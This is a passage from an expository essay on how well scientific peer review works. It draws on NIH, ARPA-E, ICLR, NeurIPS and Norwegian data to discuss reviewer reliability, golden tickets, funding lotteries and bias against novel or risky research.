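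Comparing rejected papers with one another removes the advantage of appearing in the famous journal, because none of them did. Card and DellaVigna (2020) made this comparison in a study of about 30,000 submissions to four leading economics journals, mostly from 2004 to 2013. Economists usually post drafts of their papers online, so Card and DellaVigna could count citations to drafts as well as to published versions, and they missed fewer papers as a result. By Clancy's account, submissions with better recommendations from reviewers were more likely to end up among the 2% most cited. Among the rejected papers, those with better recommendations also had more citations. Visibility may still explain part of this difference, since a paper that impressed one journal's reviewers may also impress the next journal's and so appear somewhere more prominent.

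Paine and Fox (2018), in *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, accounted for visibility differently, by comparing previously rejected ecology papers with other papers in the journal that finally published them, so both had the same journal's readership. The rejected papers had, on average, only 40% as many citations as the median paper in their new journal, a much larger gap than reviewers' scores usually predict. The difference may partly reflect what editors know beyond the scores, as at Jackson's journal, where decisions predicted citations better than ratings did.

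Journal reviewers may not be trying very hard to predict impact. Clancy describes a study by Teplitskiy and Bakanic (2016) of 167 articles published in the *American Sociological Review* in the 1970s. It found no significant relation between reviewers' scores and later citations. Only about 20% of the reviewers' positive comments and 6% of their negative ones concerned the choice of topic. Most comments were general impressions, judgments of the argument or specific criticisms. The sample contained only accepted papers, and the narrower range of scores may also have hidden a modest correlation.

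### Letting one person overrule the panel

Some funders let one person choose against the reviewers' advice. The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Department of Energy, hires technical experts as programme directors for three-year terms. Outside reviewers score each full proposal, but the director recommends which ones to fund, and the agency's head nearly always agrees. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) examined 1,216 ARPA-E proposals from 2009 to 2015, with an average of three reviews each.

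If each programme had chosen the same number of proposals strictly by average score, 55% of the 165 completed projects would not have been funded. If directors had ignored the scores entirely, the figure would have been about 69%, so the directors followed the reviewers only loosely.

The projects with low scores did about as well as the rest. They were 5.5 percentage points less likely to have led to a publication, 2.6 points more likely to have led to a patent application and 3.1 points more likely to have reached a commercial milestone such as private investment. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the margins of error were about 15 to 23 points either way, so the study could easily have missed a substantial gap. Even the oldest projects had had only six years to produce anything, which is early for energy technology.

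The scores could be informative even if the results were equal, because the directors, like the NIH staff who made awards out of score order, may have picked the best of the low-scoring proposals. They might, for instance, have discounted a critical reviewer who works far from the proposal's subject. It would help to know how the well-scored proposals that directors passed over would have turned out, but Goldstein and Kearney could not observe that.

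Among proposals with the same average score, the directors tended to choose those on which reviewers disagreed. A high score from the most favourable reviewer raised a proposal's chances, but a low score from the harshest did little to reduce them.

A "golden ticket" turns that preference into a rule by letting one reviewer advance a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given one to each reviewer in one of its programmes since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation proposed trials in its budget request for 2027. Supporters argue that averaging reviewers' scores favours proposals nobody objects to over those that one well-informed reviewer strongly backs. Reviewers would have many chances to use a ticket. In part of one Swiss funding competition, at least one reviewer voted above the funding boundary for 53 of the 239 unfunded proposals.

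Funded grants are a poor place to test this argument, because a proposal with one enthusiast and several critics usually gets no money. Researchers found no link between reviewer disagreement and citations in the 227 grants from the unnamed funder that Gallo and colleagues studied, but few of those grants can have had such divided reviews. Wang therefore turned to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference that publishes reviewers' scores even for papers it rejects. The main sample contains 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024, excluding 2020, when the conference used a different scoring scale.

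Wang imagined that the conference had extra places to fill each year, equal to 10% of the number of papers it had accepted. That makes 686 places in all. The test was which rule for filling them would have picked the papers that later did best. Wang measured success by where each paper's citations over two years ranked among all that year's submissions. (Here a higher percentile is better, unlike at the NIH.)

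Consider three rejected papers with scores of 6, 5 and 5; 8, 3 and 3; and 6, 6 and 1.

- **Panel mean** favours the paper with 6, 5 and 5, whose average of 5.3 is the best.
- **Highest score** favours the paper with 8, 3 and 3.
- **Minority support** looks at the gap between the two highest scores. It also favours the paper with 8, 3 and 3, which has a gap of 5. Wang adjusted this gap for the panel's average and the number of reviewers, so a paper ranks high only if its gap is unusually large for a paper of its standing.
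- **Score variance** rewards disagreement of any kind. It ranks 8, 3 and 3 level with 6, 6 and 1, because an enthusiast and a detractor count equally.

The table gives each rule's advantage over a lottery among the rejected papers, in percentile points. The three-year figures cover papers up to 2022.

| Rule | Extra places equal to 1% of acceptances | 10% | 10%, citations over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
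| Panel mean | +10.7 | +6.6 | +11.1 |
| Highest score | +9.2 | +5.6 | +9.0 |
| Score variance | +0.7 | +1.9 | +3.6 |
| Minority support | +3.8 | −1.1 | −1.1 |

When the number of places equalled 10% of acceptances, ranking by the panel mean beat ranking by minority support by 7.75 points (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09). Minority support and a lottery probably differed by less than five points, which Wang treated as practical equivalence. Wang set that margin after seeing preliminary results, and the equivalence did not hold when the number of places equalled 5% of acceptances.

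A simple model explains why an enthusiast's support might be worth so little. Suppose each reviewer's score is the paper's quality, q, plus a random error, e. Averaging the scores keeps q and shrinks the error. The gap between the two highest scores is (q + e₁) − (q + e₂) = e₁ − e₂, so quality cancels out, and ranking papers by this gap ranks them by error alone. That should do no better than a lottery, which is about what Wang found. If lone enthusiasts had often known something important that their colleagues missed, minority support should have done better. Ranking by the highest score works because that score still contains q, but its advantage disappeared once Wang adjusted for the panel mean.

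Wang also matched papers with at least one score above the estimated bar for acceptance to papers with none, pairing them by year, number of reviewers and average score. In the 698 pairs with known citations for both papers, the difference in citations was only 0.17 percentile points. When the averages are equal, a higher score from one reviewer must be offset by lower scores from others, and the two effects seem to have cancelled out.

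The advantage of the panel mean is also evidence that scores are informative well below the acceptance line. The 686 places are 6.5% of the rejected papers, and if scores follow a bell curve, the top 6.5% average 1.95 standard deviations above the mean. Their gain in citations was 6.6 percentile points, or 0.25 standard deviations, which implies a correlation of about 0.13 between scores and citations (0.25 / 1.95). The same calculation for citations over three years gives about 0.21. Both correlations are higher than the 0.09 among funded NIH grants, even though the pool excludes every paper the conference accepted.

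Wang could not verify citations for 3,214 of the rejected papers, or 30%. Coverage was at least 96% in each year up to 2021, but only 55–61% from 2022 to 2024. In a sample of 150 papers with no confirmed match, a closer search found 8 and identified uncertain candidates for 107. Wang repeated the analysis, assigning the missing papers the lowest percentile, the percentile for zero citations or the average for rejected papers. The panel mean's advantage over a lottery ranged from 5.1 to 9.9 points, and the estimate for minority support stayed slightly below zero.

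The missing papers could still overturn the result in principle. Of the 686 papers selected under minority support, 231 had no known citation count. For the rule to beat a lottery by five points, those papers would have to rank about 18 points above the average rejected paper. That would mean enthusiasts were right mainly about papers that are now hard to trace, which seems unlikely. The panel mean's lead over minority support was also larger, at 11 points, in the years up to 2022, for which Wang could trace 86% of the papers.

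A more serious limit is that Wang compared average citations, whereas supporters of golden tickets care about rare breakthroughs. A rule could do no better than a lottery on average and still find more exceptional papers. Novel work may also take longer than two or three years to gain recognition. In addition, ICLR's reviewers did not hold actual tickets. A reviewer with only one ticket would probably save it for a paper they strongly believed in, but reviewers may give a score of 8 with less conviction. ARPA-E's directors, unlike a fixed rule, could also read the reviews and decide which champion to believe. Wang's results count against treating a lone high score as a sign of hidden quality, but they don't show whether a person can use such scores well.

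### Why weak work looks easier to spot

Reviewers often seem competent at turning away weak work but poor at recognising the best, and part of this contrast is arithmetic. Suppose scores and outcomes follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.3, and a journal accepts the best-scored tenth of its submissions. About 71% of the papers it accepts will turn out better than the median submission, but it will also reject about 69% of the papers that end up in the top 1%. Reviewers in this example are as good at the top of the range as at the bottom. They miss most of the best papers because their skill is modest and the journal has few places.

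A list of famous rejections is therefore poor evidence that reviewers fail to recognize great work. Comparing groups with better and worse scores is more informative, and the better-scored groups usually contain more successes. Regular NIH projects produced top papers more often than stimulus projects, and economists' recommendations helped to predict which submissions would be among the most cited. At ICLR, choosing papers by the panel's mean score beat a lottery by the most when there were the fewest places to fill. Yet 93% of the regular NIH projects that published anything had no paper in the top 5%, so a good score is still a weak predictor of whether a particular project will be a great success.

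The evidence is thinnest for the weakest proposals. The stimulus money went only to proposals that panels had already rated well, and ARPA-E screened applicants on short concept papers before inviting full proposals. Journals receive more weak work, but that work is also the most likely to go unpublished. Jackson and colleagues found no published version of 88 of the 331 papers their journal rejected, and citations cannot show whether those papers were bad or their authors gave up.

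## How often reviewers agree about the same work

Reviewers who disagree about a proposal cannot all be right about its impact. The more they disagree, the less reliable their scores are, and a score's correlation with any outcome cannot exceed the square root of its reliability.

The limit follows from treating a score as the sum of random error and T, the average score that a very large number of similar reviewers would give the proposal. If ρ is the score's reliability, then

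r(score, outcome) = r(T, outcome) × √ρ.

If a review score has a reliability of 0.25, and the average score from many reviewers would correlate with later citations at 0.4, then the single review score correlates with citations at only 0.2. Even if the average predicted citations perfectly, the single score's correlation with them could not exceed 0.5.

### From one reviewer to a panel

A single reviewer's score is not very reliable. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) cites reliability estimates from earlier studies of 0.17 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation (NSF), 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund and 0.29 at a Norwegian funder.

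Funders usually act on the average of several reviewers, which is more reliable. The formula for its reliability, R = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), is called the Spearman–Brown formula. Solving it for k gives the number of reviewers needed for any target:

k = R(1 − ρ) / (ρ(1 − R)).

Researchers commonly call a reliability of 0.75 "good". To reach it, a funder needs k = 3(1 − ρ)/ρ reviewers per proposal, where ρ is the reliability of a single reviewer's score. Rounded up, that is six reviewers when ρ is 0.37 (k = 5.1) and fifteen when ρ is 0.17 (k = 14.6). Few funders could recruit fifteen reviewers for each proposal.

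Adding reviewers also improves prediction less than it improves reliability. At ρ = 0.25, going from four reviewers to eight raises the reliability of the average score from 0.57 to 0.73. If the average of four reviewers' scores correlated with citations at 0.20, the average of eight would correlate at about 0.23.

### Giving the same proposals to new reviewers

In 1981, Jonathan Cole, Stephen Cole and Gary Simon published the classic test, a repeat of the NSF's postal reviews of 150 recent proposals, 50 each from chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. The NSF had funded half of them. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences sent each proposal to an average of between three and four new reviewers, about as many as the NSF had used.

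Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, gives the correlations between the old and new average ratings as 0.60 in chemical dynamics, 0.66 in economics and 0.62 in physics. By the Spearman–Brown formula, these imply a reliability of 0.30 to 0.36 for one reviewer. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* gives a range of 0.18 to 0.37 for the NSF and describes it as the reliability of average ratings. That range fits single reviewers better, because two sets of averages that unreliable would have correlated at only 0.18 to 0.37.

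Cole and colleagues ranked the proposals by each set of ratings and found that a quarter of them fell in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. They called these cases reversals of the NSF's decision and concluded that about half of a proposal's fate depended on which reviewers it happened to get. Harnad objected that the reversals add nothing to the correlations. This is correct, because two bell-shaped sets of scores with a correlation of 0.62 will put about 29% of proposals in different halves. Nor had anyone reversed an actual decision. NSF officers also read the reviewers' comments, and they normally funded 36–41% of new proposals in these fields, not half. Harnad's objections show that the word "reversal" is misleading, but with a correlation of about 0.6, a proposal's rating can still depend a good deal on which reviewers it gets.

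Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, estimated the role of luck without a second set of reviews. They used the scores that 45 panels of seven to thirteen members gave to 2,705 proposals at Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council in 2009. To imitate a slightly different panel, they drew at random from the real panel's scores, so that some members' scores counted twice and others not at all. They then ranked the proposals again, and repeated this many times.

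Of the 620 proposals the council had funded, 59% sometimes fell below the funding line. Among all the proposals, 9% always won funding, 61% never did and 29% sometimes did. One proposal ranked anywhere from fifth best in its panel to worst.

The 59% includes grants that only a few of the imitation panels ranked below the line, so it does not mean that most of the funded researchers would have lost their grants with another panel. On the other hand, all the scores came from people who had sat through the same discussion, and Graves and colleagues expected two independent panels to differ more than the imitation ones did.

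Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated NIH review with 43 experienced reviewers and 25 real applications. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the level expected by chance. In slides for an NIH meeting, Carnes and Pier (2017) reported an alpha of 0.08 for individual reviewers before discussion. Discussion brought members of the same panel closer together, but alpha between panels was −0.05 afterward.

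Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, reports that each reviewer was consistent in how they turned the weaknesses they found into a score, but that different reviewers did this differently. The near-zero agreement also depends heavily on which applications were chosen. According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, the NIH had eventually funded all of them, some immediately and the others after revision, so the reviewers were comparing good proposals with very good ones.

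### Two committees for the same paper

Conferences can run a cleaner experiment, because the papers are finished and a second committee can judge a random sample of them. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence did this in 2014 as program chairs of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They sent about a tenth of its 1,678 submissions to two independent committees, each with at least three reviewers and an area chair who oversaw the decision. Before seeing the results, Cortes guessed that the committees would disagree on 25% of the papers, and Lawrence guessed 20%.

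Cortes and Lawrence revisited the results seven years later in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger repeat of the experiment at the 2021 conference. Annual submissions had grown more than fivefold by then.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
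| Papers sent to both committees | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Split decisions expected from random choice | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee did not accept | 49% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The finding that drew the most attention in 2014 was that a different committee would have rejected about half the accepted papers. That estimate is based on only about 44 acceptances per committee, and Cortes and Lawrence gave a plausible range of roughly 38–62% for the share that would still be accepted. The 2021 result makes the estimate much more reliable.

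Cortes and Lawrence also tried to measure how much of a score reflected one reviewer's personal opinion. Their model treats each score as the sum of the quality on which reviewers agree, the reviewer's habitual harshness or leniency, and the reviewer's particular opinion of the paper. The variances of these three components were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for harshness, shared quality accounts for 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27), or 50%, of the variation. They considered this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the committees.

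However, the 50% is for one reviewer, while the 0.55 is for averages of at least three. If each reviewer had a reliability of 0.50, averages of three should correlate at 0.75. A correlation of 0.55 implies a reliability of only 0.29 for one reviewer, so personal opinion probably played a larger part than the model suggests. A likely explanation is that reviewers on the same committee influenced each other before settling on their scores, which would make them appear to have independently recognised the same quality.

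### What the NeurIPS scores predicted

In 2021 Cortes and Lawrence compared the 2014 scores with the logarithm of each paper's citation count. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers identified poor papers well but did badly at identifying good ones.

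The evidence for that contrast is weaker than it looks. Accepted papers span a narrower range of scores, which alone would reduce a correlation of 0.22 to about 0.15. The remaining gap between 0.15 and 0.05 could be chance.

Reviewers had also marked papers that might have a major impact. Among accepted papers, these marks predicted citations slightly better, with a correlation of 0.16, although the two committees' marks correlated with each other at only 0.27. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing both makes reviewers more confident and attracts citations. This fits the earlier finding at a medical journal that clarity predicted citations better than originality did.

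Random disagreement between reviewers cannot be the main reason the predictions were so weak. Scores with a reliability of 0.55 can have a correlation of up to 0.74 with any outcome, far higher than these scores achieved. Dividing the correlation of 0.22 for rejected papers by 0.74 gives 0.30, so averaging the scores of even an unlimited number of similar reviewers would probably have raised it only to about 0.3, or a little more. The rest of the gap must come from errors the reviewers shared, things nobody could have foreseen, or the poor fit between citations and what the reviewers were judging.

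### Close calls and missed flaws

Many of the split decisions in 2021 were close calls. The share of inconsistent decisions falls from 23% to 16% if a rejection is counted as agreeing with a borderline acceptance, and an ordinary acceptance as agreeing with a borderline rejection. Beygelzimer and colleagues later showed some of the chairs responsible for split papers what the other committee had written. In 48% of the responses, the chairs said the paper could have gone either way. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right.

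The split was more serious for 24 other papers, on which each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or a similar earlier paper that the other had missed.

The committees agreed least about the very best work. One picked 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or other special recognition and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about one paper, and a correlation of 0.59 would produce about seven. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from the difficulty of picking a small group with noisy scores. Some probably also comes from the chairs considering whether a paper would interest a broad audience.

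The experiment had some flaws. Its 23% disagreement rate counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Huang (2026) calculates in *The Review Lottery* that the rate is 26.6% without those papers. Some authors also argued harder for the copy with the better scores. In 50 cases they responded only to that copy's reviews, but just two of those papers were accepted, so this can't explain many of the disagreements.

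According to Huang, these two experiments remain the only direct measurements of how often a new conference committee would change the decision. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) bases its case for redesigning conference review on them. Huang instead used the public scores of 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025 to estimate how much reviewers of the same paper differ, then simulated two committees. The simulated committees disagreed on about 20–25% of papers, with no clear trend while submissions grew 24-fold. The true figure may be higher, because with four reviewers per paper the method gave 21.9% for 2021, well below the 26.6% in the NeurIPS experiment.

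*APRES* (2026) found much less disagreement between committees of language models than between the human committees at NeurIPS, especially when the models came from the same family. This is weak evidence that the models judge papers better than people do, since similar models are likely to make similar mistakes.

### Where the disagreement comes from

If a few habitually harsh or lenient reviewers caused most of the disagreement, funders could replace those reviewers or correct their scores. Hesselberg and colleagues tested whether this was the case, using 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders between 2013 and 2024. Their main analysis used 89,284 of the reviews, 84% of them from the Research Council of Norway. They published their questions and methods before analysing the data.

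All reviewers scored applications from 1 (poor) to 7 (excellent). Hesselberg and colleagues measured disagreement as the distance between a reviewer's score and the average score from reviewers in the same role. If three reviewers give an application 4, 5 and 6, their distances are 1, 0 and 1. The average distance across the data was 0.57 points.

No characteristic of the reviewers or applications made much difference. Disagreement was 15% higher among experts chosen for their knowledge of the subject, although Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted the opposite. It was 6% lower among reviewers who had to examine applications in depth. Disagreement also fell by about 12% over ten years.

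Differences between individual reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in how far scores fell from the average. That figure could reflect erratic reviewers as well as harsh ones, since both would often score far from the average. Hesselberg and colleagues tested harshness more directly by rescaling each reviewer's scores to remove habitual harshness or leniency, and disagreement fell by only about 1.5%. This is hard to reconcile with the very different scales that Pier and colleagues saw reviewers use, but it fits the 2014 NeurIPS scores, where harshness and leniency contributed about 9% of the variance.

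Differences between applications accounted for 24.1% of the variation, and 55.2% was residual, meaning that the reviewer, application, programme and funder did not explain it. Most of another 17.6% reflected one small funder with only twelve reviewers. Hesselberg and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to ambiguity in particular applications and to variable human judgment.

These percentages support a somewhat weaker conclusion, because they describe variation in how far scores fall from the reviewers' average, not variation in the scores. When an application has two reviewers, both are always equally far from their average, so some of the variation between applications comes from arithmetic. Purely random error of the same size for every application would also leave a large residual. The 55.2% therefore doesn't measure how much of a score comes from chance or how much of the disagreement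 no reform could remove.

The residual also combines lasting opinions with passing ones. A reviewer may have given a low score because they dislike the method, and would do so again next month, or because they were having a bad day. Separating the two would require the same reviewer to score the same application twice, and the Norwegian data include no repeat scores.

The data clearly show how reliable reviewers' scores are at each funder. The last column shows how many reviewers each application would need for their average score to reach a reliability of 0.75.

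| Funder | Reliability of one reviewer | Reviews per application | Reliability of the average | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 0.29 | 4.7 | 0.65 | 8 |
| Kavli Trust | 0.26 | 4.5 | 0.61 | 9 |
| Research Council of Norway | 0.23 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 11 |
| Foundation Dam | 0.18 | 4.6 | 0.50 | 14 |

### Can low agreement be harmless?

Harnad argued that science needs some disagreement and that a panel can be more useful because its members see different things. Suppose a project's value is the sum of its importance and the quality of its method, which are unrelated, and one reviewer judges only importance while the other judges only method. Their scores will be unrelated, yet the average will reflect the project's value perfectly. The Spearman–Brown formula would wrongly give that average a reliability of zero, because it treats every difference between reviewers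 as error.

A second panel with the same mix of expertise would then reach the same verdict as the first, but real panels agree far less than that. The correlations of 0.55 to 0.66 between separate groups at the NSF and NeurIPS are about what random error would produce if each reviewer had a reliability of around 0.3. When one NeurIPS committee caught a faulty proof that the other missed, the disagreement was informative, but the decision on the paper still depended on whether it happened to get a reviewer who could spot the fault.

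More expertise does not seem to make reviewers agree more. The Norwegian result suggests this, and *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* also found that pairs of reviewers with more expertise were no more likely to agree on which applications deserved funding than pairs with less. This may be because specialists notice more of the questions on which their field is divided.

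Cortes and Lawrence offer a different defence, that inconsistent mistakes can be better than consistent ones. If half of all committees wrongly reject a certain kind of unconventional paper, its authors can succeed on a second attempt, but they never will if every committee shares the same prejudice.

Another objection is that agreement looks low because the proposals are so similar. Reliability depends on how much proposals differ as well as on how much reviewers disagree. Suppose real differences between proposals contribute 0.3 of the variance in single scores and error contributes 0.7. If a funder keeps only proposals whose quality has half the original standard deviation, the real variance falls to a quarter of 0.3, or 0.075, while the error stays at 0.7. The reliability of one reviewer then drops from 0.30 to about 0.10, even though the reviewing is no worse. That is close to the agreement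 Pier and colleagues found among applications the NIH had funded. The Foundation Dam is a milder case. Its reviewers differed less in their scores for the same application than those of any other Norwegian funder, but its scores also varied least between applications, and its reliability was the lowest.

This objection explains much of Pier's result but not the low reliability elsewhere, because NeurIPS drew its papers at random from all submissions and the Norwegian data cover ordinary applications of mixed quality. Pier's result still matters to a funder with many strong proposals and little money, which has to choose among similar ones.

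### Drawing lots near the funding line

Some researchers conclude that funders should choose by lottery among proposals they cannot tell apart. Graves and colleagues suggested that panels fund the clearly best proposals, reject the clearly weak ones and draw lots for those in between. Pier and colleagues went further. They recommended removing only the weaker proposals and choosing at random among the rest, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications*.

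In 2011, Graves and colleagues knew of no research funder that used a lottery. New Zealand's Health Research Council introduced one for small exploratory grants in 2013, and the Swiss National Science Foundation and the British Academy later adopted partial lotteries. Applicants in New Zealand mostly accepted the lottery for exploratory grants but were more divided about using it for other grants. Their opinions are weak evidence of whether a lottery funds better or worse research.

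The NIH studies allow a rough estimate of how many citations a funder would lose by using a lottery. Suppose it can afford half of the proposals between the 10th and 20th percentiles. The winners' average percentile would be 12.5 if it funded them in score order and 15 if it chose them by lottery. In Fang and colleagues' data, each one-point improvement in percentile was associated with 9.6 more citations, so the lottery would lose about 24 citations per grant, or 8% of a typical total near 300. Li and Agha's estimate with full controls implies a loss of about 4%. The signal in the scores is better described as small, although *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* says that there is essentially none between the 2nd and 20th percentiles. A funder might accept that loss if a lottery reduced favouritism or shortened panel meetings.

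A lottery held after full review would save applicants very little. In Australia, applicants bore 85% of the A$47.9 million cost of the 2009 competition and spent a median of 22 working days on each proposal. To save them much of that cost, the funder would also have to ask for shorter applications.

Lotteries could also provide the test of peer review that Lindner and Nakamura called for. A funder would choose at random among proposals with a wide range of scores and later compare the scores of the funded proposals with the research that resulted.

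## What reviewers misjudge in the same direction

Reviewers who disagree about most proposals may still share a bias, and averaging their scores would not remove it. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned reviewers to proposals so that they could look for shared biases without measuring the proposals' quality.

### An experiment at a medical school

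A US medical school invited ideas for research on hormone-related disease and received 150 short proposals, each by a single author. Boudreau and colleagues recruited 142 of the school's researchers to review them. About a third had published on such diseases, a third had only co-written papers with someone who had, and a third had no connection with the subject. Each reviewer scored 15 proposals for their likely impact, from 1 (lowest) to 10, without knowing who had written them or who else was reviewing them.

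A librarian labelled each proposal with terms from Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), the standard vocabulary for indexing medical papers. Boudreau and colleagues defined novelty as the share of a proposal's pairs of terms that had never appeared together in the medical literature. A proposal with 12 terms, about the average, has 66 pairs, so if six are new, its novelty is 9%. They ranked the proposals by this share.

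Reviewers gave lower scores to the more novel proposals. In a linear fit, the most novel proposal scored 2.67 points below the least novel one, other things being equal, which is about one standard deviation of all the scores (2.6). The drop came mainly from the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the more conventional ones, slightly more novelty raised the score.

More reviewers would not have helped. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points after allowing for differences between proposals and between reviewers. Each proposal had about 14 reviewers, so averaging their scores had already reduced the random error to about 0.45 points. Scores for novel proposals were no more scattered than the rest, so novelty did not simply make proposals harder to judge.

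The evidence on novelty is weaker than the random assignment might suggest, because the researchers could not assign novelty at random. Their estimate adjusts for topic, length and the author's publications and citations, but only 689 of the 2,130 reviews had the necessary data. At 14 reviews per proposal, that is about 49 proposals, which is few for so many controls. Boudreau and colleagues also acknowledge that the most novel ideas may have been worse bets on average, in which case the low scores were sound forecasts.

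### Do novel papers fare badly elsewhere?

How novel research later fares gives some idea of whether reviewers are wrong to score it low. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, followed the citations of research articles published in 2001 across all fields. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list paired journals that no paper since 1980 had cited together, and they gave more weight to pairs of journals with little in common. One such paper identified how valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, acts on cells. It cited 42 journals, which make 861 pairs, nine of them new. The discovery prompted many studies of the drug as a cancer treatment.

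Highly novel papers were more likely than others to rank in the top 1% by citations, but also more likely to receive very few citations. A reviewer who marks down novel work could therefore judge its chance of failure correctly but underestimate its chance of a breakthrough.

In the first few years, novel papers were less likely than others to be highly cited, and their eventual advantage came from citations in other fields. Studies that rely on early citations can therefore miss a prejudice that reviewers share, because a paper's first readers may undervalue it too.

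Novel papers also tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors. Leading journals may have rejected them, or their authors may have submitted them to lower-impact journals in the first place. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan couldn't tell which, because they had data only on published papers.

Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, examined 27,323 manuscripts submitted to *Cell*, *Cell Reports* and 47 physics and other physical-science journals, including manuscripts that were rejected. They also used pairs of journals in reference lists, but measured how rare each pair was compared with chance rather than whether it was entirely new. A manuscript's novelty depended on its most unusual pairs and its conventionality on its typical pair, so it could rank high on both.

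The journals accepted 32% of manuscripts on average. The acceptance rate was 5.9 percentage points higher (95% interval 3.3 to 8.6) for the most novel fifth of manuscripts than for the least novel fifth. The journals favoured conventionality even more, by 19.9 points, although *Cell* did the opposite. Manuscripts generally did best when they made a few unusual connections within an otherwise familiar literature.

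Editors account for much of this preference. They sent the most novel fifth of manuscripts out for review 5.6 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, and at *Cell* the gap was 14.5 points. The outside reviewers' recommendations were not strongly related to novelty in the combined data. Wadley reports in *Journal editors, reviewers don't show bias against novelty*, a university news article, that reviewers also disagreed no more about novel manuscripts than about others. The study is therefore evidence that journal reviewers don't penalize novelty, but only limited evidence that they reward it.

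The NIH also renewed grants more often when the work was novel. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) studied 103,164 funding periods of R01 grants between 1980 and 2015. Renewal was more likely when a grant's papers contained more pairs of MeSH terms that had first appeared together within the previous three years.

| Study | What reviewers judged | What counted as novel | How the most novel work fared |
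|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and colleagues | Untried proposals | Subject terms never combined before | Lower scores |
| Azoulay and Greenblatt | Grants with results, due for renewal | Subject terms first combined in the past three years | More renewals |
| Teplitskiy and colleagues | Finished manuscripts | Journals rarely cited together | More acceptances |
| Wang, Veugelers and Stephan | Published papers only | Journals never before cited together | Lower-impact journals, but more papers in the top 1% |

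One explanation for the conflict is that results can persuade sceptical reviewers. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite a similar theory that novel ideas do well when their authors have evidence to show. Reviewers in the medical school experiment had only an argument to judge and marked novelty down, while journals and renewal panels could see results and did not mark it down. This explanation fits the studies well, but they also differ in their fields, their stakes and how they measure novelty. An unusual pair of journals in a reference list may reflect a borrowed statistical method, whereas a new pair of subject terms is more likely to reflect a new question.

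Novel submissions may also be stronger than conventional ones, because scientists who expect resistance may send a leading journal only their best novel work. The higher acceptance rate for novel work would then hide a penalty against it. Teplitskiy and colleagues partly address this by comparing manuscripts that reviewers liked equally, and they find that editors still favoured the novel ones. Because this comparison uses reviewers' opinions as the measure of quality, it can show that editors prefer novel work but not whether reviewers are prejudiced against it.

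### Reviewers and risk

A project can be novel without being risky. The idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers contradicted decades of medical opinion, but testing it was fairly simple. Azoulay and Greenblatt define a risky project as one whose possible outcomes are more spread out, or less well understood, than those of the alternatives. They measured risk in four ways, using the papers each grant had already produced, and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the least risky tenth. The NIH renewed 45% of all grants in the sample.

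| Sign of risk | Difference in renewal rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A wide gap between the grant's most and least cited papers | −9.5 |
| At least one highly disruptive paper | −11.1 |
| Topics new to the investigator | −6.9 |
| Topics that nobody else funded through the same panel was working on | −4.0 |

A paper is disruptive in this sense if later papers cite it without citing the work it was built on. The usual index is

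D = (f − b) / (f + b + k),

where f is the number of later papers that cite only the paper itself, b the number that cite both the paper and its references, and k the number that cite only its references. If f is 6, b is 2 and k is 2, the index is 0.4. An index of 1 means that everyone bypasses the earlier work, and −1 means that everyone who cites the paper cites its sources too.

Most of the citations behind the first two measures came after the renewal panels had made their decisions, so the panels could not have seen them. They must have been marking down something that accompanied a disruptive or uneven record, such as an unfamiliar method or a weak paper. Grant holders who never applied for renewal also count as failures, although Azoulay and Greenblatt think most grant holders did apply. More generally, researchers have only proxies for risk, as a Brookings (2023) essay on NIH funding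 points out.

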